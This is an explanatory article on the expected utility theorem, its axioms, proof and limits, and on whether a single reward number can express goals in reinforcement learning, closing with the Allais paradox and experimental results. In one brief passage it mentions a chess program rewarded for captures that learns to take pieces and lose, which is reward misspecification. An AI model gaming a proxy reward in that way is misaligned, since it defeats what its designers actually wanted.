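# The expected utility theorem and the independence axiom as the basis for scalar objectives in reinforcement learning

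## What are lotteries, utilities and rewards?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, that scores what happened. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. People rarely describe what they want as one number, so this practice needs a defence, and the usual one comes from economics. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choice under risk. If a person's preferences among risky prospects satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then the expected value of some numerical function, called the utility function, ranks the prospects exactly as the person does. Much of the argument over whether a single reward number is enough concerns independence, which requires, roughly,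 that a preference between two prospects stay the same when both are mixed with the same third one.

### Lotteries and preferences

An outcome is anything that might happen and that matters to the chooser, such as a sum of money, a holiday or a whole game of chess. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives an example, here called A, with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Its mean payoff is $180. A guaranteed $180 is also a lottery, with all the probability on one outcome.

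A lottery's prize can be another lottery. The mixture pA + (1−p)C gives lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes this as tossing a biased coin to decide which lottery supplies the outcome. If C pays nothing for certain and the coin is fair, the mixture pays $100 with probability 0.25, $300 with probability 0.15, $200 with probability 0.1, and nothing with probability 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities across stages like this assumes that only the overall probabilities matter, an assumption called reduction of compound lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats it as a technicality, which it is for a coin toss followed by an immediate prize. The assumption matters more in reinforcement learning, where the stages can be far apart and the agent can act between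 them.

A preference relation ranks lotteries using the basic notion "A is at least as good as B." If B is also at least as good as A, the chooser is indifferent; if not, the chooser strictly prefers A. The ranking need not follow average payoffs. Someone may strictly prefer the certain $180 to lottery A, though the means are equal.

A utility function u gives each outcome x a number u(x). The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by probability, which is the sum of p(x)·u(x) over all outcomes. This average is only meaningful if the numbers represent more than the order of the outcomes. Suppose one fifty-fifty lottery has outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. Their expected utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery ranks higher. If the 5 were a 10, the order of the four outcomes would be the same, but the second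 lottery would have an expected utility of 5 and rank higher.

Preferences among lotteries show how far apart outcomes are in utility, which a ranking alone does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can find her utility for Bangkok by offering her a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the gamble and Bangkok for certain. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Some philosophers think this number measures something real, such as strength of desire, while others regard it as a convenient way to write down preferences. On the second view, an agent can maximise expected utility without containing a utility function.

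### The reinforcement learning loop

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has a small example in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that is enough for most purposes here. A mobile robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. At each step it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

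The agent repeatedly gets an observation and takes an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new observation. The history is the record of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given either the whole history or just the present state.

In a Markov decision process, the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, whatever happened earlier. Sutton and Barto regard this as a restriction on the state more than on the world, since the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's motor wears out with use, battery level alone is no longer enough to serve as the state, and the designer has to add the wear. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the latest transition.

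The return is the sum of the rewards along a history, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 have a plain sum of 12. With γ = 0.5, their discounted return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. Discounting gives distant rewards less weight. It can also keep the return finite in a task that never ends. If such a task gives a reward of +1 at every step, the plain sum is infinite and useless for comparing policies, but with γ = 0.9 the return is 10. The return from any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step, and much of the theory and most of the algorithms use this recursive form.

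### A policy is a choice of lottery

Expected utility theory and reinforcement learning meet at one simple fact: a policy, running in a given environment, produces a probability distribution over histories. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write the distribution out. Let e be the environment's probability for each observation given the history so far, and π the policy's probability for each action given the history and the latest observation. A history o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, … then has probability

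e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

A history's probability is a product of factors that come alternately from the environment and the policy. In a given environment, a policy therefore determines a distribution over histories. This distribution is a lottery whose outcomes are histories, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery.

The can-collecting robot shows it in miniature. Say the battery is low and two steps remain. To keep the numbers easy, let a search on a low battery find exactly one can with probability 0.9 and otherwise kill the battery, and let a search on a full battery always find one can. After a rescue the battery is full. A policy of searching both times, with no discounting, gives this lottery:

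| What happens | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A can, then another can | 0.81 | 2 |
| A can, then a dead battery | 0.09 | −2 |
| A dead battery, then a can | 0.10 | −2 |

A policy of recharging and then searching gives a certain return of 1. Searching twice has a higher mean return, 1.24, so it is better under the standard objective.

Two of those histories differ but have the same return. Whether the difference matters depends on what we count as an outcome. An operator who would much rather have the breakdown late than early needs to treat whole histories as outcomes. If she only cares about the total, she can treat the return as the outcome.

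The environment also limits which lotteries are available. For example, no policy gives the robot a return of 2 for certain. But a preference relation, as the theorem uses it, ranks all lotteries, including those that no policy could produce, so Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment. This is a demanding requirement, because a goal must then include preferences between lotteries that the agent will never have to choose between.

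Mixtures, however, are easy to produce. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start, remembers the result, and searches twice on heads but recharges first on tails, its distribution over histories is the half-and-half mixture of the two lotteries above.

Endless tasks need one more convention, because a lottery over infinite histories is awkward to handle. Bowling and colleagues cut the histories off at n steps and compare the resulting lotteries. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good for all sufficiently large n. They acknowledge that other conventions would also work.

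### Sutton's reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, the textbook's first author, is that any goal or purpose can sensibly be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal is the reward, a single real number at each step. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the hypothesis began as a way to organise thinking about goals, and that researchers now often presuppose it, much as computer scientists presuppose the Church–Turing thesis about what computation is. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy put it, and every goal can be understood as maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

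Three claims are packed into that one sentence, and a person can accept some without the others:

- Goals rank lotteries. To have a goal is to have a preference relation over distributions of histories.
- The ranking goes by an expected value. Each history has a number, and a lottery is better when its average number is higher.
- The number is a sum of rewards. The value of a history is the total, perhaps discounted, of what the agent receives step by step.

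Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure. If so, a goal that involves both may leave some pairs of lotteries unranked.

The claim about expected value can fail even when the ranking is complete. For example, an operator might judge the robot only by its worst possible return. She would then rank searching twice equal to a certain −2, since searching twice might return −2. No utility function reproduces this ranking. The expected utility of searching twice is 0.81·u(2) + 0.19·u(−2), which equals u(−2) only if u(2) = u(−2), but she prefers a return of 2 to a return of −2.

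A utility over complete histories cannot always be written as a sum of rewards that each depend on a single transition. Suppose a robot collects cans, and its operator values each can only if it is the first from its room that day. She can assign a utility to every complete history. But each transition records only a battery level and an action, not whether the robot has already collected a can from that room, so rewards based on single transitions cannot add up to her utility. Either the state must include which rooms have already yielded a can, or the reward must depend on earlier transitions.

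Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which a ranking of lotteries can be represented by expected utility. It takes the ranking as given and does not show that utility can be written as a sum of rewards over time. That requires a further condition on preferences, so the theorem alone does not justify reward maximisation.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish between preferences that belong to the agent and preferences that belong to its designer. In practice, the designer's are usually the ones that matter. Sutton and Barto write from the designer's perspective and treat the reward as a way to communicate what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. They would reward a chess program for winning and never for taking pieces, because a program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

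### Return, utility and the reward signal

The literature uses "reward", "return" and "utility" loosely. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) calls the expected return "expected utility". Shakerinava and colleagues say they will use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably. This does little harm in their settings, but it obscures the difference between reward and utility, which is central to a discussion of risk.

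The reward is the number an agent receives at each step. The return is the total of those rewards along one history, so it is random under a given policy. The utility of a return is another number, which measures how good that return is, and we infer it from choices between lotteries. *Utility versus Reward function*, a post from the AI safety community, explains part of the difference by noting that an agent receives rewards but never receives utility.

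A reward number means very little on its own. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent. An exercise in Sutton and Barto illustrates this with a maze-running robot. The designer gives the robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and finds that it never gets any faster. Every successful run has a return of 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the rewards don't represent the designer's preference for speed. A reward of −1 per step fixes this.

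Adding a constant to a utility function never changes its ranking of lotteries, because every expected utility rises by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward, however, can change which policy is best. If we add 2 to every reward in the repaired maze, each step gives a reward of +1, so the best policy is to stay inside forever. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c does not change which policy is best, because it raises every return by c/(1−γ).

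During training, the reward signal also changes the agent. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this causal role is the important one. On that view, rewarding a program for picking up trash strengthens whatever internal routines led it to do so, and the reward should not be read as a measure of how good clean floors are. Whether a trained agent ends up caring about its reward is an empirical question. The theorem cannot answer it, because it covers only what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, not how the agent acquired those preferences.

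The distinction between a return and its utility matters most where there is risk. Consider two policies. Policy A gives a return of 4 or 16 with equal probability, and policy B gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both have a mean return of 10. Which one an expected-utility maximiser picks depends entirely on the utility function:

| Utility of a return G | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
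|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 10 | indifferent |
| √G | 3 | 2.24 | A |
| G² | 136 | 200 | B |

An agent with the square-root utility maximises expected utility and is also risk-averse about return, meaning that it chooses the less spread out of two gambles with equal means. The square root is concave, so each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, and the extra 4 at the top of B's range does not make up for the missing 4 at the bottom. Economists explain ordinary caution about money in the same way. In *Choice Under Risk*, Isaac gives the example of a person with one dollar who turns down a fair coin toss that would either double it or lose it.

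The theorem therefore does not require maximising the mean return. The standard objective of reinforcement learning rests on an additional, unstated choice to set utility equal to return. The can-collecting robot's operator may reasonably choose otherwise. If she assigns a utility of 0 to a return of −2, 0.9 to a return of 1 and 1 to a return of 2, then searching twice has an expected utility of 0.81 and recharging first has 0.9. She recharges first, which lowers the mean return by 0.24 but violates none of the axioms.

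A risk-averse agent values each extra unit of return less the more it has already collected. With a square-root utility, one more unit adds 1 to the utility of an agent that has nothing and about 0.05 to that of an agent that already has 100. A reward function that depends only on the latest transition cannot capture this difference unless the state includes the running total.

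## How does the expected utility theorem turn preferences into one number?

The can-collecting robot's operator might give a return of 1 a utility of 0.9. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that number comes from her choices. The theorem starts with her ranking of lotteries, in which the only numbers are the probabilities. If the ranking satisfies four axioms, one number per outcome is enough to reproduce the whole ranking.

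### The four axioms

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ≻ B for "A is strictly better than B", and A ~ B for indifference. The axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then αA + (1−α)C ~ B for some probability α from 0 to 1.

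Suppose a shop manager is sending a parcel that can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries over these outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them, even if no courier offers those lotteries.

Transitivity is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the lecture notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between any two sums of money no more than a cent apart. By transitivity, she is also indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

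Suppose the manager prefers one courier to another, and a coin toss decides whether the parcel goes by courier or by ordinary post. Independence requires her to still prefer the coin toss with the first courier to the coin toss with the second, because the post is the same in both. The Allais paradox is a well-known case in which people violate this axiom.

Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. The manager prefers on time to late and late to lost, so continuity requires some gamble between on time and lost that she finds as good as a guaranteed late delivery. If she would always choose the late delivery over even a one-in-a-billion risk of loss, no such gamble would exist. Shakerinava and colleagues say this axiom makes a single number sufficient, since without it utilities become lists of numbers in order of priority.

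### The theorem

Let there be finitely many outcomes, and write A(x) for the probability that lottery A gives to outcome x. A ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

A ≽ B exactly when Σ A(x)u(x) ≥ Σ B(x)u(x).

The function u is also nearly unique. If another function v represents the same ranking, then v(x) = k·u(x) + c for some constants k > 0 and c.

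Von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed numerical utility mainly in words in the first edition of their book on game theory (1944) and promised to publish a proof in a journal. They instead added it as an appendix to the second edition (1947).

Any expected-utility ranking satisfies the axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because they hold for real numbers. Independence holds because mixing both A and B with C multiplies the difference in their expected utilities, EU(A) − EU(B), by p without changing its sign, so the ranking stays the same. For continuity, when B ranks between A and C, giving A the weight α = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)) makes the mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. If A and C tie, any weight works.

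### The proof, step by step

To prove the other direction, we construct u from the ranking by comparing every lottery with one family of simple lotteries. Let b be a best outcome and w a worst one, and let R(α) be the lottery that gives b with probability α and w otherwise.

1. **Find the best and the worst (completeness and transitivity).** These two axioms let us put the outcomes in order, and a finite list has a top and a bottom. If b ~ w, all outcomes are equally good. Independence then makes all lotteries equally good too, and any constant serves as u. From here on, suppose b ≻ w.

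2. **Show that a higher chance of the best is better (independence).** First compare R(α) with w, for any α above 0. R(α) is αb + (1−α)w, and w is the same as αw + (1−α)w. The only difference is that one has b where the other has w, so R(α) ≻ w. Now compare R(0.8) with R(0.6). We can build R(0.6) by playing R(0.8) with probability 0.75 and taking w otherwise, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. We can build R(0.8) by playing R(0.8) with probability 0.75 and R(0.8) again otherwise. The two differ only in the remaining quarter, where one has R(0.8) and the other has w. So R(0.8) ≻ R(0.6). The argument works for any α > β > 0, with β/α in place of 0.75.

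3. **Find each outcome's break-even probability (continuity).** Every outcome x lies between b and w, so continuity supplies an α with R(α) ~ x. There is only one, because by step 2 two different values of α would give gambles that are not equally good. Call this α the utility of x. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

4. **Replace each prize by its equivalent gamble (independence).** Take a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. It is a mixture of x₁ with everything else. Since x₁ ~ R(u(x₁)), independence lets us put R(u(x₁)) in place of x₁ and get a lottery exactly as good as L. Do the same for x₂ and the rest. Transitivity links the n replacements, so the final lottery is still exactly as good as L.

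5. **Collapse the result to one probability (reduction of compound lotteries).** The final lottery can only end in b or w. Its overall chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the expected utility of L. Therefore L ~ R(EU(L)).

6. **Compare (transitivity and step 2).** Each of two lotteries L and M is exactly as good as its own gamble between b and w. So L ≽ M exactly when L's gamble has at least as high a chance of b, which means EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

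On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is therefore the chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The proof uses independence twice. Reduction of compound lotteries is not a separate axiom, because it follows from defining a lottery as a probability distribution.

Parsert and Kaliszyk, in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*, call the number in step 3 the calibration probability. They have also checked the theorem by computer, in code that introduces each assumption only when the proof needs it. The current version of that code, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2026), proves step 2 from completeness, transitivity and independence alone. It then assumes that the set of outcomes is finite, starting with the proof that a best and a worst outcome exist. It adds continuity last, to obtain the calibration probability.

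Uniqueness follows quickly. Suppose v represents the same ranking. Each outcome x is exactly as good as R(u(x)), so both must have the same expected value under v:

v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))·u(x).

So v is u multiplied by the positive number v(b) − v(w), plus the constant v(w). Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

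### Choosing a courier

We assign utility 1 to the manager's best outcome, an on-time delivery, and utility 0 to her worst, a lost delivery. To find the utility of a late delivery, we offer her a choice between a guaranteed late delivery and a gamble between on-time and lost, and we vary the odds. She takes the gamble when the chance of on-time delivery is 0.9, but prefers the late delivery when it is 0.6. If she is indifferent at 0.8, a late delivery has utility 0.8.

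Two couriers are available:

| Courier | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

We can now replace each late delivery with its equivalent, a gamble with a 0.8 chance of arriving on time and a 0.2 chance of being lost. This gives Express a 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.78 chance of arriving on time and Standard a 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.82 chance. She should therefore choose Standard, even though Express's actual chance of arriving on time is far higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.30.

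She does not need to know her break-even probability exactly. The two couriers tie when a late delivery has a utility of about 0.73, and Standard is better at any higher utility. If she would accept worse odds than 0.73 to avoid a late delivery, Express is better.

Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the choice. If we multiply them by 50 and subtract 10, the three outcomes have utilities of 40, 30 and −10, and Standard still has a higher expected utility than Express, 31 to 29. Squaring the original utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the choice to Express. Late's utility drops to 0.64, which gives Express an expected utility of 0.764 and Standard 0.716.

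With n outcomes, this method takes n − 2 break-even questions, and the answers fix the ranking of infinitely many lotteries. Extra questions can test whether the person satisfies the axioms. Suppose the parcel can also arrive damaged, and the manager is indifferent between that and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of on time and a 0.6 chance of lost. If she satisfies the axioms, she should also be indifferent between a late delivery and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of on time and a 1/3 chance of damaged, since 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8, the utility of a late delivery. If her break-even probability is far from 2/3, her preferences violate at least one axiom, or she has misjudged one of the gambles.

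### What the theorem leaves open

The utility function u summarizes preferences the agent already has. The axioms constrain how those preferences relate to each other, but they don't determine which outcomes are worth wanting. For example, a saboteur who wants parcels to get lost can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility of 1 for lost and 0 for on time.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the chooser calculates anything. The manager compared gambles, and we worked out the 0.8 afterwards. Saying that she prefers late to lost because late has more utility would be circular, since we derived the utilities from her preferences.

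Utility also need not be linear in money or return, as the robot operator's preferences have already shown. If her utility were linear in return, she would be indifferent between a certain return of 1 and a gamble with a 0.75 chance of 2 and a 0.25 chance of −2, because the gamble's mean return is also 1. Her utility of 0.9 for a return of 1 means that she is indifferent only when the chance of 2 is 0.9, and the difference between the two probabilities measures her caution.

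The zero and unit of a utility function are conventions, so two people's utility functions have no common scale. Adding them, for instance to combine the preferences of several users, requires a separate decision about how much one person's unit counts relative to another's.

Shakerinava and colleagues see two advantages in using the theorem to specify rewards. A designer can state the goal without knowing how the environment works, and can tell which of two bad policies is worse.

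### Infinitely many outcomes

The proof used finiteness to get a best and a worst outcome, and again to finish replacing prizes in step 4. A missing best or worst outcome is the easier problem to fix. Denti builds a utility function on each stretch of the ranking between two lotteries. He fixes the scale by giving the same two reference lotteries the values 0 and 1 in every function, so the functions agree where the stretches overlap.

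Step 4 is harder to repair. Suppose the outcome is a return, which can be any number from 0 to 1. An agent scores each lottery by adding up the probabilities of the individual numbers, and prefers higher scores. A certain return of 0.3 scores 1, and so does an even gamble between 0.3 and 0.7. A return drawn uniformly from the interval scores 0, because each number has probability zero.

This agent satisfies all four axioms, because the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. Yet no utility function represents its preferences by expected utility. All certain returns are equally good to the agent, so u would have to be constant. The uniform draw would then be just as good as any certain return, but the agent ranks it differently. Replacing prizes one at a time never finishes for the uniform draw, which has infinitely many possible prizes, and the axioms only cover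 mixtures of two lotteries at a time.

The usual remedy is a stronger continuity axiom. It requires that if every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as B, and the sequence converges to A, then A is also at least as good as B. The strange agent violates this axiom. An even draw from 10 equally spaced returns scores 1, and so does one from 1,000 or a million. As the number of returns grows, these lotteries converge to the uniform draw, which scores 0.

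Unbounded utilities cause a different problem. Suppose a lottery gives utility 2 with probability 1/2, utility 4 with probability 1/4, utility 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If this lottery is mixed with a terrible outcome, the total stays infinite however small the lottery's share. No mixture is then exactly as good as an ordinary pleasant outcome, so the continuity axiom fails. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, therefore starts with lotteries that have finitely many possible outcomes and covers general probability distributions in a later chapter, with further axioms and bounded utilities.

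Reinforcement learning can run into both problems, since returns are real numbers and histories can be endless. Bowling and colleagues use the convention of cutting histories off after n steps. With finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many histories of length n, so the finite proof applies. For returns, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 keep the total within a fixed range, and a continuous utility function on that range is bounded.

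In 1953, I. N. Herstein and John Milnor generalized the theorem. They replaced lotteries with any collection of things that can be mixed, as long as the mixing obeys a few rules, such as multiplying out the weights when one mixture is inside another. They also used a weaker independence axiom. In the form that Qin and Shubik (2015) give, it requires only that if A ~ B, then a 50-50 mixture of A with C is as good as a 50-50 mixture of B with C. Repeated halving extends this to weights such as 1/4 and 3/4. Extending it to every weight also requires continuity, and Denti notes that the proof becomes much harder.

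Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom concerns only the mixing weights. For any A, B and C, the weights at which a mixture of A and B is at least as good as C must form a closed set, meaning one that contains its boundary points. The weights at which C is at least as good as the mixture must also form a closed set. This is enough for step 3. When C lies between A and B in the ranking, neither set is empty, and completeness ensures that every weight from 0 to 1 is in at least one of them. An interval cannot be split into two nonempty closed sets that don't overlap, so some weight belongs to both, and that weight is the break-even probability.

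Their theorem allows infinitely many certain outcomes. It gives a linear function U on lotteries, meaning that U of a mixture is the weighted average of U of its parts. The strange agent's score is such a function. Denti gets from U to an expected utility by splitting the lottery into its certain outcomes, which works directly only when there are finitely many of them.

### Machine-checked proofs

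Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the finite theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of the assumptions in this formalisation is wrong. Lean cannot detect this kind of error because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions are the intended ones.

The problem is Li's continuity axiom, which requires that whenever A ≽ B ≽ C and A ≻ C, some mixture of A and C, with a weight strictly between 0 and 1, is strictly better than B. If B is A itself, some mixture of A and C must be strictly better than A. But Li proves from independence, in the same paper, that A is strictly better than every such mixture. The axioms therefore contradict each other unless the agent is indifferent among all lotteries.

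The existence theorem is correct but applies to almost no cases. It seems to need only a small repair, which is to restrict the axiom to cases where A ≻ B ≻ C and handle ties separately.

Li's paper also has sections on AI, where several of the "guarantees" are assumptions:

| Statement | Status in Li's paper |
|---|---|
| A utility function exists | Proved, but only total indifference satisfies the axioms |
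| The utility function is unique up to scale and constant | Proved; the result needs no continuity axiom |
| Expected-utility rankings satisfy independence | Proved for every utility function |
| Reward models learned from consistent data have complete and transitive preferences | Assumed: the code declares it as an axiom |
| Safe exploration policies preserve the axioms | Assumed: the proof returns a condition from the definition of such a policy, and that condition covers only completeness and transitivity |
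| The code extracts a utility function from preferences | Not implemented: a placeholder gives every outcome utility 0 |

In a demonstration with four technology stocks, the sample preferences rate every lottery at least as good as every other. This is total indifference, the only case that satisfies Li's axioms. A comment in the code lists utilities of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.65 for three of the stocks, but neither the indifferent preferences nor the placeholder could have produced those numbers. The safety condition for an aligned AI is also weak. For any lottery with a chance of catastrophe, it requires only that some lottery be at least as good, and the catastrophic lottery itself meets that requirement.

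*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, July 2018) is an older and better machine-checked proof of the theorem, written for a different proof assistant, Isabelle. It has almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas, and it proves both directions of the equivalence for any finite, non-empty set of outcomes. Its continuity axiom is the break-even version with weights of 0 and 1 allowed, so the axiom also holds when options tie.

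## What does the independence axiom add to the other axioms?

Even without the independence axiom, a ranking of lotteries can be reproduced by giving each lottery one number. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* cites the economist Gérard Debreu's theorem that if a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, some function V gives better lotteries higher numbers. Continuity here means the stronger version, which concerns converging sequences of lotteries.

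The shop manager's parcel shows one way to construct V. Suppose she considers no courier better than certain on-time delivery or worse than certain loss. Suppose also that, among gambles where the parcel either arrives on time or is lost, she always prefers a higher chance of on-time delivery. By continuity, every courier then has a break-even chance, just as every single outcome did. This is the chance of on-time delivery that makes such a gamble exactly as good to her as the courier, and V can assign each courier that number.

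What we can't yet do is calculate V for a courier from the utilities of on time, late and lost, because replacing each prize with its equivalent gamble takes independence. With the axiom,

V(pA + (1−p)C) = p·V(A) + (1−p)·V(C)

for all lotteries A and C and every p. V is then linear in the probabilities, so it is an average over outcomes. Without the axiom, V can depend on the whole distribution in any continuous way.

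The other axioms already justify ranking options by a single number. Independence adds the justification for computing that number by scoring each outcome by itself and averaging the scores. Reward functions rely on this, because the score they give a history doesn't depend on which other histories could have happened.

### The probability triangle

With only two outcomes, independence adds nothing once the chooser always prefers a higher chance of the better one. The smallest case where it matters has three outcomes, and every lottery over them can be drawn as a point in a right-angled triangle. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina (1990) puts the probability of the worst outcome, p₁, on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best, p₃, on the vertical axis. The middle outcome has the remaining probability, 1 − p₁ − p₃. The corner at the origin gives the middle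 outcome for certain, the right-hand corner gives the worst, and the top corner gives the best. Moving up or left always improves the lottery.

An indifference line connects lotteries that the chooser finds equally good. With continuous preferences and no further axiom, these lines slope upwards but can bend, and we can't infer much about their shape in one part of the triangle from their shape in another.

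Betweenness, an axiom weaker than independence, makes indifference curves straight. It requires that if two lotteries are equally good, every mixture of them is equally good too. These mixtures form the line segment between the two lotteries, so the whole segment lies on one indifference curve. Different indifference curves can still have different slopes. Under betweenness, the value v of a lottery solves the equation Σ p(x)·u(x, v) = v, in which an outcome's utility depends on how good the whole lottery is. Someone who satisfies betweenness would not pay to get or avoid a coin toss between two equally good lotteries, while someone whose indifference curves bend might.

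Independence also makes the indifference lines parallel. Mixing each of two equally good lotteries half-and-half with a third moves both points halfway towards the third, so the segment between them halves in length but keeps its direction. Independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good, so the indifference line through them is parallel to the original line. The same argument with other mixtures shows that indifference lines have this slope throughout the triangle.

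That slope is (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂), where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes. For the manager it is 0.8/0.2 = 4. To accept one more percentage point of loss, she needs four more points of on-time delivery, with all five points taken from the probability of late delivery. Moving from Standard to Express offers only about 2.7 points of on-time delivery per point of loss, so she stays with Standard. Independence requires her to use the same rate whether the parcel is almost sure to arrive or almost sure to be lost.

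### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais thought that reasonable people do not use a constant rate. His best-known example, which he published in 1953, has two choices. In the usual dollar version, we can describe the four options with 100 equally likely lottery tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
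| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The first choice is between A, a certain $1 million, and B, a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and D.

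No utility function allows this. Preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) leaves

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1),

which is the reverse of the first result. The table shows the same thing without algebra. A and B have identical prizes on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Independence tells the chooser to ignore the shared tickets, and then the two choices are one choice.

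In the triangle, A is at the origin, B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). The segments AB and CD both have a slope of 10. If the indifference lines are parallel, a person chooses A and C when the lines are steeper than 10, and B and D when they are flatter. A person who chooses A and D must have lines that are steeper than 10 near the origin and flatter than 10 near the right-hand corner, a pattern that Machina calls fanning out. He suggests that people take fewer risks on the first eleven tickets when the other 89 are good. Someone who would almost certainly have been a millionaire doesn't want to be the unlucky one with nothing, while someone who expected nothing is more willing to gamble.

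### How often people choose this way

The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, chose A and D when he first saw the problem. On reflection, he decided he had made a mistake. But Machina reports three studies in which subjects read arguments for and against expected utility, and none found a predominant shift towards choices that fit the theory.

The pattern is much more common in some experiments than in others. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. Their data include experiments from Conlisk (1989), Blavatskyy's *The reverse Allais paradox* (2013), and Huck and Müller (2012), who tested both students and a representative sample of the Dutch population. The table gives the shares of subjects who satisfied the axiom,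 who chose A and D, and who made the opposite violation by choosing B and C.

| Experiment | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Satisfied the axiom | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, basic version | 8.8 million, imaginary | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, in three stages | 8.8 million, imaginary | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, pilot | 44, real | 89.8% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample | 5.7 million, imaginary | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
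| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample | 28, imaginary | 78.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
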